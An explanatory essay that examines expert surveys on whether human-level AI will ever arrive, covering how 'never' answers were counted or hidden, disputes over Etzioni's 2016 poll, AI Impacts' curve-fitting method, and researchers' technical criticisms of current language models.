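The extremes are also hard to believe. More realistically, the fellows who didn't respond may have differed somewhat from those who did. If they were twice as likely to say "never", the overall share would be 40%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 18%. So "never" would still be a minority view among the fellows even if the two groups differed fairly strongly, though it could be a large minority.

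### Why sceptics might stay away

At least one firm sceptic, Hubert Dreyfus, refused to take part. He was a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference that supplied one of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, and he replied to them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Dreyfus considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided and thought merely writing such questions showed bias. Müller and Bostrom had anticipated this reaction in their letter to the most cited authors, which they used to urge people to respond even if they thought the exercise futile.

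To investigate this problem, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than was typical for that group. The one from the philosophy conference gave dates earlier than that group's average but later than its median. For a 90% chance of HLMI, this person's date was 169 years later than the median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

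That conclusion is fair within limits, but the test was unlikely to reach the people it was meant to find. Somebody with Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would have ignored the second request as well, and 25 of the 28 people asked ignored it or refused. But Emerj overstates the problem when it reports that Müller and Bostrom noted many likely disbelievers among the non-respondents, because they only raised the possibility and quoted one man.

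A decade later, Thomas Dietterich similarly declined to fill in Grace and colleagues' 2023 questionnaire after reading it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Dietterich is a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni polled. He objected mainly to the questionnaire's emphasis on existential risk, but also to questions that told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also did not respond, but that was because she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. If most non-respondents are like Mitchell, we can infer little about their views on AGI from their silence.

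Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, paying $50 and sending several reminders. Of the people they reached, 15% responded. They then used public information to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. This probably had little effect on the results, because respondents' HLMI forecasts did not differ significantly by citation count. But public records don't contain opinions about AGI, so the comparison could not detect whether sceptics and enthusiasts responded at different rates.

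### Enthusiasts on the guest list

Müller and Bostrom's choice of people had the opposite effect to Dreyfus's refusal. Participants from the AGI conferences made up 72 of the 170 respondents, or 42%. They were by far the most likely to respond, while the response rate outside this group was about 22%. The AGI group also expected HLMI sooner: its median date for a 90% chance was 2065, compared with 2070 to 2093 in the other three groups.

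Including the AGI conference participants could have lowered the "never" share only slightly at the 50% mark. Even if all seven people who answered "never" came from the other groups, they would make up only 7% of the remaining 98 people. The effect could have been larger at the 90% mark, where 28 people answered "never". If all of them came from the other groups, the share would be 29%, slightly above Etzioni's 25%. Müller and Bostrom's paper doesn't give the "never" answers by group, so 7% and 29% are only the maximum shares without the AGI conferences.

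Inviting only ordinary AI researchers would not fully remove the problem. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and that the most hopeful are more likely to work on AGI. A young scientist convinced that machines will never think may well choose another field, and a survey of AI researchers would then miss that person even if everyone invited replied.

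The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public forecasts made since 2000. The median date for human-level AI was 2033 among AI researchers working on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. But the last median comes from only six statements, and AI Impacts concedes that expertise could also explain the pattern, since people who work on a problem may know better how close it is to being solved. Zeng and Sun also found no such gap in "never" answers, which is evidence against a large effect on the belief that AGI will never arrive.

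### Etzioni's headline and the one he could have had

These difficulties came up in a public argument within weeks of Etzioni publishing his poll in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. He was answering Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn on his survey with Müller. The article's headline was that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. According to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, Etzioni combined the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years" with those who had answered "never", and reported that 92% thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

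Etzioni's 92% combines people who thought superintelligence would never happen with people who thought it would happen eventually. One fellow, for example, wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never" after commenting that it would take far more than 25 years.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, more than half of the most cited authors saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly for humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried about the risk, so Etzioni had counted him as evidence for a view that he rejected. They added that Etzioni's reasoning would also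 let people ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

They also argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had thought even a 50% chance of HLMI was more than 25 years away, so it was no surprise that most fellows said the same about superintelligence. FHI, the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked and Dafoe was a research associate, reported that the two had analysed the surveys in more detail and found similar results. The argument is convincing about dates but less so about "never", because the 25% is close to the earlier survey's result only when compared with the 16.5%.

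They pointed out that the same answers would equally have supported a headline announcing that 75% of experts consider superintelligent AI inevitable. This shows how much depends on how the answers are grouped, since the same 54 fellows who said "more than 25 years" make up most of both Etzioni's 92% and the 75%. But the alternative headline would also misdescribe the fellows, because picking a date shows that someone expects superintelligence, not that they think it is inevitable.

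Dafoe and Russell ended with a warning about the word "never". On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and designs for reactors and bombs followed within a few years. The story is a good reason not to treat even an eminent expert's "never" as settling the matter. It is a weaker reason to think that today's sceptics are wrong, because people remember Rutherford's remark for having failed so badly, and other predictions of this kind, such as that nobody will ever build a perpetual-motion machine, have held up well.

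Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his poll as unique data on a subject that needed it, but did not address the points about the 75% or Rutherford. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

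## What do surveys without a "never" option show?

The newest and largest surveys of AI experts don't include "never" as an answer. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can only give a low probability, name a very distant year or leave the question blank. The results therefore don't directly show how many experts would answer "never", but they do limit how large that share could be.

### Four chances in five

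The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It used its demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also estimated the year in which this would happen, if it does.

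The median expert answered 80%. If the panel does agree by 2100, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also answered 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees by 2100, so the probability for each date has to be multiplied by the 80% chance that it does. That gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, which puts the date by which AGI is as likely as not at around 2057 rather than 2050. These figures are rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

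The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI never arrives, but also the chance that it arrives in 2130, or that it arrives in 2060 and half the panel denies it. Suppose a panelist is 95% sure that a system meeting the definition will be on sale before 2100, and sees an 85% chance that most of the panel will then agree. This panelist should answer about 81%, almost exactly the median, despite having little doubt that AGI will arrive by 2100. Another panelist could answer 80% because they see a one-in-five chance that AGI is impossible.

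The 20% may not include any chance that AGI never arrives. On the figures above, the chance that AGI has still not arrived falls from 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100, halving in 35 years. If it kept halving at that pace, it would be down to 1% by about 2250. The panel's answers are also compatible with it staying at 20% forever.

It is easy to mistake a forecast about the panel for a forecast about the world. According to the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers including the blogger titotal found this kind of error in an earlier report on the panel, and the institute then corrected it.

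The number of experts who answered below 50%, or below 10%, matters more here than the median, but the institute's summary gives only medians. A median of 80% could mean that nearly half of the experts answered below 50%, or that none did. Panelists also described what might block AGI by 2040, but those obstacles may not be permanent.

The panel also forecast AI's progress on software tasks. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Such fast progress could lead the panel to forecast earlier dates for AGI, but it is much less relevant to the last 20%, because someone can accept any amount of progress on software tasks and still think AGI is impossible.

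### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts has run the longest series of large expert surveys, with editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Some respondents estimated when HLMI, in the strict sense that covers every task, will be feasible. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. The table shows when each edition's combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

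| Edition | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 edition, with 2,778 respondents, is the best documented. The 2024 edition came out in September 2026, 21 months after respondents filled it in. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, 10% of the researchers invited replied, and 1,580 of them remained in the analysis. The organisers think the 2024 edition probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

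A 50% date is a poor measure of how many people say "never", so a date that moves nineteen years closer doesn't show that fewer people say it. If ten of 100 respondents put HLMI at 0% forever, the average still reaches 50% once the other 90 average 56%, so the ten delay the date only a little. If those 90 then come to expect HLMI sooner, the date moves closer even though none of the ten has changed their mind.

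### A curve that always reaches 100%

AI Impacts combines the answers in a way that makes the sceptics even harder to see. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents are given the probabilities and name the years, while the other half are given the years and name the probabilities. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average crosses 50%.

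The curve is a gamma distribution. Two adjustable numbers control how late and how steeply it rises, and the researchers choose them to minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the person's answers. Whatever the two numbers are, the curve keeps rising towards 100%, so it represents every respondent as certain that HLMI will arrive eventually, even if they think it might never arrive.

The simplest gamma curve assumes the same chance of arrival in every year, so the probability of arrival within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). If someone gives HLMI a 15% chance of arriving within 40 years, λ is −ln(0.85)/40, or about 0.004, which is roughly a 0.4% chance each year. The curve reaches 50% after ln(2)/λ, or about 170 years, and 99% after about 1,130 years.

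That fairly describes someone who expects slow, steady progress. But the 15% could also come from someone who thinks current research has a 15% chance of succeeding within 40 years, and that nothing else will work if it fails. This person's probability should stay at 15% forever, but the curve raises it to 99%. In the real survey, the other two answers would also shape the curve, and it could rise more slowly, but it could never level off at 15%.

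Respondents type their answers into a text field, so a sceptic can write "never". Grace and colleagues converted such answers into 100,000,000 years. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 60, and write "never" for 90%. Any gamma curve that comes close to the first two answers is practically at 100% long before 100 million years have passed. The best fit therefore matches those two exactly and misses the third by ten percentage points. The resulting curve passes 90% after about 135 years and 99% after about 230, even though the respondent said the chance would never reach 90%. This helps to explain why Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the exact number they substituted for "never".

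Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a similar distortion in the actual data for 2023. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which shrank the doubt from one in ten to one in 5,000. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, and in the worst ones the curve passed through two of the three answers and missed the third, which was always the one for 10% or 90%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. The gamma curve therefore has little effect on the headline date, but it distorts the record of what the doubters believed. The flexible curves only partly correct this, because they too must end at 100%.

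### Who wrote "never" anyway?

Because "never" is converted to 100,000,000 years, even a few such answers are easy to detect in an average. If one person in 200 writes "never", the group's average rises by 500,000 years. Adamczewski published the averages for 2023, so we can work out how many people could have written it.

About 850 people estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Their average answer was 41 years for 10% and 1,310 years for 50%. A single "never" would have pushed either average above 100,000 years, so nobody gave that answer for those two levels. The average for 90% was about 457,000 years, so at most four people (0.5%) answered "never". About 390 people answered the same question about full automation of labour, and at most two of them answered "never" for 10%, three for 50% and four for 90%, or about 1% at most.

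Müller and Bostrom's survey did offer a "never" box, and 16.5% of respondents chose it when asked by what year HLMI would be 90% likely to exist. That is more than thirty times as many, even though their definition of HLMI was much easier to satisfy, which should have produced fewer "never" answers. Ten years of progress in AI probably explains part of the difference, and who was surveyed may explain some too. But the box surely explains a large part of it. People who have to say how many years something will take are likely to type a number, even if they have some doubt that it will ever happen.

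A few sceptics may have skipped the question instead. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, 96% of the people who saw a given question answered it on average, and 90% answered the most-skipped question. The researchers also discarded 95 answers because the year was not a number, out of 17,793 answers covering every milestone in the survey. Too few answers are missing to hide a large group of sceptics, although a group of 4% could have gone uncounted.

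At least 85% of the people who gave years for HLMI thought it had a 50% chance of existing within 50 years. So at most about 15% of them can have believed that it would probably never exist, even if everyone who gave a later date believed this.

The other half of the respondents, who gave probabilities for fixed years, were more doubtful. Their median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and about 15% of them put it at 10% or lower. Anyone who gave HLMI less than a 10% chance of ever existing must also have given it less than 10% within 40 years, so at most about 15% of this half could have held that view. Up to half of them could have thought that HLMI would probably never exist, but only if nobody who gave it less than 50% within 40 years expected it later. That seems very unlikely given how the first half answered.

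### Eight hundred years of tail

Doubt about full automation of labour was much more common. When asked for the chance that it would happen within 50 years, at least 15% of respondents answered 0%, and the median answer was only 10%. In this version of the question, 0% is the closest available answer to "never", but someone who expects full automation in 2150 could also answer 0%.

When Adamczewski plotted the individual curves for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster was close to 0% and another was close to 100%. By 2500, most curves were near certainty, but a substantial minority were still far lower. The curves for HLMI never split so sharply. Since a machine that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, it is hard to see what knowledge would justify such different answers. Respondents may find it easier to doubt that a machine will be a surgeon than that it will do some abstract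 "task".

The lagging minority pushes the later part of the average forecast back by centuries. In the original analysis, the combined forecast for full automation reaches 50% in 2116 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, though hardly anyone expects machines to take over the last jobs in the 29th century. The gap is so long because the average includes the sceptics' curves, which keep rising only because gamma curves must. If the fitted curves could level off below 100%, the average might never reach 80%.

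Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight, and recommended reporting how far apart the experts are. For 2103, the middle half of the curves ran from 25% to 100%, so a quarter of the curves still gave machines less than a 25% chance of being able to do everything people do at work eighty years after the survey. Much of that is extrapolation, since half of the respondents gave no answer for any date beyond 40 or 50 years. The spread is still a better guide to the size of the doubtful minority than any of the median dates, though that minority includes people who expect a very long wait as well as people who think machines will never get there.

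### The last few per cent

Two smaller surveys date from between the first and second AI Impacts editions. *Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2020) reports a 2018 survey of people at AI conferences about the share of paid human tasks that AI could do. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% was therefore expected to take as long as reaching 90%. This suggests that much of the spread toward very late dates in such surveys comes from the words "every" and "all" in the questions, and that many people who seem to doubt AGI doubt that AI will be able to do every task.

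Grace and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and that 524 took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the paper on that survey, gives 2060 as the 50% date for human-level machine intelligence, almost the same date as AI Impacts' surveys gave in 2016 and 2022. Half of the probability lies after 2060, but the date doesn't show how much of that half is for later years such as 2070 and how much is for never.

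The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more informative because its organisers asked about 2100 directly. In 2022, 88 superforecasters and a number of experts exchanged arguments and forecasts about threats to humanity. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster put the chance that he would do so at about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

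LEAP's superforecasters, answering in 2026, gave AGI a little over 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The forecast chance of AGI by mid-century had about doubled in four years, while the chance of no AGI by 2100 had only fallen from 25% to 20%. The comparison is shaky because the two questions differ in how they define AGI and in who has to be convinced that it has arrived. If it is even roughly right, AI progress in those years persuaded forecasters that AGI would come sooner, but did much less to persuade them that it would come at all. Perhaps their remaining doubt was mostly about war, regulation or disagreement over definitions, which better models do not resolve. Or perhaps people are reluctant to say 95% about anything as far away as 2100.

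### What readers get to hear

These surveys produce no "never" share, so writers quote a date instead, usually the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation, where the doubt is concentrated.

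Even a careful summary can hide respondents' scepticism. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives both dates, but explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts had told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A reader of the review could easily attribute the later date to slow adoption by businesses, when some respondents doubted that the machines could be built.

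The most recent dated survey that let experts answer "never" is Zeng and Sun's, from 2021, the year before ChatGPT. The AAAI's 2025 survey asked instead about scaling up current methods. So nobody has measured whether the progress since 2021 has shrunk the minority who answer "never". Without that data, one side can quote 2042 as though it were the consensus, and the other can claim that many experts privately think AGI will never arrive. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full anonymised answers, which anyone can search for zeros and enormous numbers, but no analysis of them can show which respondents would have chosen "never" if it had been an option.

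Adding one question about the chance that HLMI will ever exist would be enough. LEAP's question is the closest so far, and only the year 2100 and the panel's vote would have to be removed from it.

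## What do sceptical researchers say current AI lacks?

In the most quoted finding in this debate, 76% of respondents to a survey thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The AAAI, the association whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published the survey in March 2025. The question was only about this method, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought another could succeed. The technical criticisms behind the finding are also limited to current methods. Most of the well-known researchers who make them expect machines to reach the human level, and two have founded companies to try a different approach.

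### What the 76% were asked

The AAAI (2025) survey accompanied a report by a panel of 24 senior researchers, including Oren Etzioni, Rodney Brooks and Stuart Russell. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with universities and 19% with corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

The 475 respondents chose which of the report's themes to address, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose the AGI theme. Slightly over 55% of respondents chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If between 31% and 55% chose the AGI theme, the 76% would be between 110 and 200 people. Those who chose it may also have had stronger opinions on AGI than those who skipped it, though it is hard to say in which direction.

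A respondent who gave scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI could fairly call it "unlikely". So could one who expected somebody to invent a new kind of memory next year and AGI to follow the year after, because that would take more than scaling. Respondents who considered AGI impossible should have answered "very unlikely", so they are among the 76%, but we can't tell them apart from the others by this question.

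Other results suggest that they did not make up most of it. In one, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques required for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts, as in formal logic. It would be odd for people who think nobody can build human-level reasoning to estimate what it requires, although they could treat the question as hypothetical. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 82% wanted public control over any AGI that private companies develop, and that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. The panel's chapter on embodied AI says there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents with human-level performance or beyond.

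Press coverage left out much of this. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* both made "unlikely" sound almost impossible. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* at least implied that a right path might exist. None of the three headlines denies that AGI will arrive, but a reader who remembers only "dead end" could easily think that most AI researchers deny it.

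Live Science also replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". This makes the respondents sound less sceptical than they were, because the original phrase also covers all the other methods AI researchers now use.

### Reasons from the respondents

One of the AAAI fellows whom Etzioni polled in 2016 commented that AI researchers are competing with millions of years of brain evolution. The fellow added that single-purpose programs can match or beat people, but the world isn't neatly divided into single problems. This is a reason to expect AGI to take a long time, but it would be a reason to think AGI will never arrive only if evolution had found something that engineers can't.

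In 2025, according to The Decoder, the AAAI panel found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, have gaps in causal reasoning and lack a deeper understanding of physical reality. They also lack anything like human episodic memory, the memory of particular events, and cannot learn continuously. Developers train a model and then release it, and if they later train it on new material, it tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

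LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asks its members to explain their forecasts. In its first surveys, the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI progress would level off near its 2025 state by 2030, and a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario, the one closest to what the heads of AI companies predict (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

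Some of the panelists' doubts were about money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a split between forecasters who attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, and others who expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without extra staff. A bubble that burst in 2028 could well delay AGI past 2040, the date the institute later used when it asked panelists about obstacles. It would prevent AGI permanently only if investors never returned, and they did return after each of the earlier "AI winters", when funding fell because researchers had promised too much.

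### Learning the world from text

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said early in 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to one's own actions. For example, a person carrying a full cup across a room knows what will happen if they trip, even if they haven't dropped many cups before. A machine with a good world model could predict the outcomes of several plans before acting and choose the plan with the best one.

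LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for an LLM to learn a model of that world from it. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through their eyes as the largest LLMs have from text.

He has also argued that writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time makes errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error that later tokens cannot correct. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens will be right about once in 23,000 attempts.

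The algebra in LeCun's formula is correct, but its assumption that errors can't be corrected has not held up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest such task at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the Mythos preview roughly doubled that in May. If a three-hour task takes a model 50,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would allow only one fatal error in about 224,000 tokens for an 80% success rate. Models may have become that accurate, but more plausibly they make many mistakes and fix most of them.

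The claim that current AI lacks a world model is harder to test, because researchers disagree about what counts as one. A modest requirement is that a model should keep track of a situation as it changes. *LEAPS*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests thirty models on this and on picking up a new pattern from the input, using inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Even the frontier models did much worse on both than on older tests that mainly require recalling something from a long text, and their scores dropped further as the inputs grew longer. This gives some support to LeCun's diagnosis, although a system that tracks changes poorly could still have some model of the world.

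LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every area where people are intelligent, though he dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models.

### Odd numbers and unfamiliar games

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise unreliably. They do well on cases that resemble their training data but can fail badly on cases that differ from it, a problem researchers call distribution shift. In an early test, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, which ends in 1, it still put a 0 at the end. A person shown the same examples would probably have guessed that the rule was to copy every digit. Marcus concluded that networks of this kind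 learn similarities between examples but miss rules that hold for any value.

He proposes combining neural networks with symbolic techniques, and he expects some such combination to lead to AGI, though not soon. The 61.8% of AAAI respondents who wanted at least half of the techniques to be symbolic seem to partly agree with him.

Modern LLMs are vastly larger than that network, and far fewer cases fall outside their training data. They also routinely write and run ordinary computer programs, which copy odd numbers perfectly. The dispute is hard to settle because Marcus can say that LLMs improved because developers attached the symbolic tools he had recommended, while his opponents can reply that an LLM that uses such tools when needed has overcome the weakness.

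François Chollet says LLMs are poor at acquiring new skills, whatever skills they already have. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, therefore builds its benchmarks from puzzles that a system can't have practised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives figures for ARC-AGI-2, the version released in 2025. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, taking a median of 2.2 minutes. Frontier systems scored under 5% at its release, and the best verified commercial systems were still far below the human level at the end of that year.

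Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra all but completed the harder ARC-AGI-3. The complaint about learning new skills has probably weakened more than any other in this section. The remaining objection is that the model doesn't retain what it learns. Astra's near-perfect score depended on software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Playing the games did not change the underlying model, so a new copy of Astra would have to start from scratch, whereas a person would still know a game days after learning it.

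Chollet also expects AGI. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build it by combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples it is given.

### Concepts with gaps in them

Stuart Russell objects to the way LLMs represent concepts. He told Live Science that current approaches all train "large feedforward circuits". In such a circuit, a signal passes from input to output in a fixed number of steps, without looping back. This makes some simple concepts hard to represent. In the board game Go, stones of the same colour form a group if they are connected along the lines of the board. A short program can check this for a group of any size, because it can repeat the same step until it runs out of stones. A circuit can't repeat a step indefinitely, so it needs separate machinery for larger and more winding groups.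 It therefore has to be enormous, and it is likely to learn only the kinds of group that are common in its training data. Russell described the result as "a glorified lookup table" with gaps.

His evidence is that ordinary players can beat Go programs far stronger than any human champion. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of them, using a strategy that other researchers had found by computer. The program repeatedly misjudged whether stones arranged in a ring were safe, though a human beginner could have seen that they were in danger.

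One reply is that an LLM is a feedforward circuit only while it produces a single token. It then reads that token back in and runs again, in a loop that can continue for as long as the developer allows. Reasoning models use this loop to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the Go program also had a loop. It searched through many possible continuations before each move and still lost, since it evaluated every position it reached in the same faulty way.

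Russell plainly thinks AGI is possible, since he has spent years warning about its dangers. He co-chaired the AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety, which calls a loss of human control the "obvious consequence of making machines more capable than humans". Live Science mentions probabilistic programming as an alternative to circuits, in which researchers write concepts as short programs that can handle uncertainty.

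### 109 billion operations on seventeen tokens

Most of these complaints rest on tests and examples, so better models can disprove them. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) offers a proof instead. Varin Sikka is at Stanford University, and his father, Vishal Sikka, was chief technology officer of the software company SAP.

The Sikkas start from the amount of computation an LLM does. For an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, the model performs roughly *N*²·*d* operations, however hard the question is. They ran a small Llama model on prompts of 17 tokens, and it performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations each time, whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation.

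Some tasks need more steps than that. Listing every string of *k* words from a vocabulary of *n* takes about *n*^*k* steps, which exceeds any fixed budget as *k* grows. The Sikkas then use the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It states that for any time limit, there are problems a computer can solve only with substantially more time. They conclude that when a prompt contains a task too complex for the model's budget, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate", meaning its answer will be wrong, or right only by accident. A second LLM can't reliably check the answer either, because checking may be just as much work.

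The theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns is beyond dispute, but its application to LLMs is doubtful. *N*²·*d* is the amount of computation in one pass through the model. A model that writes a million tokens makes a million passes, so its total computation grows with the length of its answer. The Sikkas reply that each pass is still limited and that developers allow far too few tokens for many complex tasks. But many limited passes can add up to a large computation, as limited steps do in any computer. The token limit may well be too low in a particular product, but developers can raise it.

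Their example of checking a route is also weaker evidence than it seems. Confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative requires checking about 10^17 routes. But a method known since 1962 finds the shortest route through *n* cities in about *n*²·2^*n* steps, which is about 420 million for 20 cities. That is less than half a per cent of the operations the small Llama model used for its seventeen tokens. An LLM may not be able to carry out this method in one pass, but counting operations doesn't rule it out.

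No person could compare 10^17 routes either, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. People use computers for such tasks, and an AI agent can too. Vishal Sikka agrees, telling Wired in an interview quoted by Futurism that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations", though he also said of LLMs on their own that "there is no way they can be reliable". The paper also acknowledges that several LLMs working together can do more than one. It takes no position on whether AGI will arrive, and a proof about an LLM on its own could not settle that question, because hardly anyone now proposes to build AGI from one.

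### From "these methods" to "every method"

Even if all these critics were completely right, AGI might still arrive. They argue that today's systems lack some ability that AGI requires, and that making the systems larger will not provide it. To conclude that AGI will never arrive, a sceptic must also claim that every method people could ever devise will lack this ability or another that AGI requires. LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Russell reject that claim, since each recommends a method that he thinks could work.

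Sceptics need more than the faults of LLMs to argue that AGI will never arrive. Some argue from mathematics that no computer program could model human intelligence. Others think intelligence depends on something no machine will have, such as a living body or consciousness. A shortage of computing power could also make AGI impossible, at least in practice.

A more modest defence comes from the history of AI. Early researchers expected programs based on logic to reach human-level intelligence, and their successors in the 1980s had great hopes for expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules. Both fell short. If scaled-up LLMs do too, a sceptic might reasonably doubt that a fourth approach would succeed.

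Under simple assumptions, three failures are a good reason to distrust the next big idea but almost no reason to think that all future ideas will fail. Suppose that every approach has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance seemed equally plausible before the first attempt. After three failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the fourth approach a 4/5 chance of failing. The chance that the next ten all fail is 4/14, or 29%, and the chance that the next hundred all fail is about 4%.

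The result is different for someone who already suspected that AGI is impossible. Suppose they gave this a 20% chance at the start and spread the other 80% as before. The three failures were certain if AGI is impossible and had a 1/4 chance of happening otherwise, so seeing them raises the 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%. A poor record can make such a suspicion much stronger, but the person needs some other reason to hold it in the first place.

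Each research tradition leaves behind tools for the next, so they aren't independent trials with the same odds. Some recent AI proofs, for example, depend on checking software that descends from the logic-based tradition. The calculation also counts LLMs as a failure, which was easier to assume in March 2025 than it is now.

### What happened after March 2025

When the AAAI survey came out, Live Science reported that benchmark scores had levelled off and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared. Russell told the site that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and GPT-6 Astra the following September.

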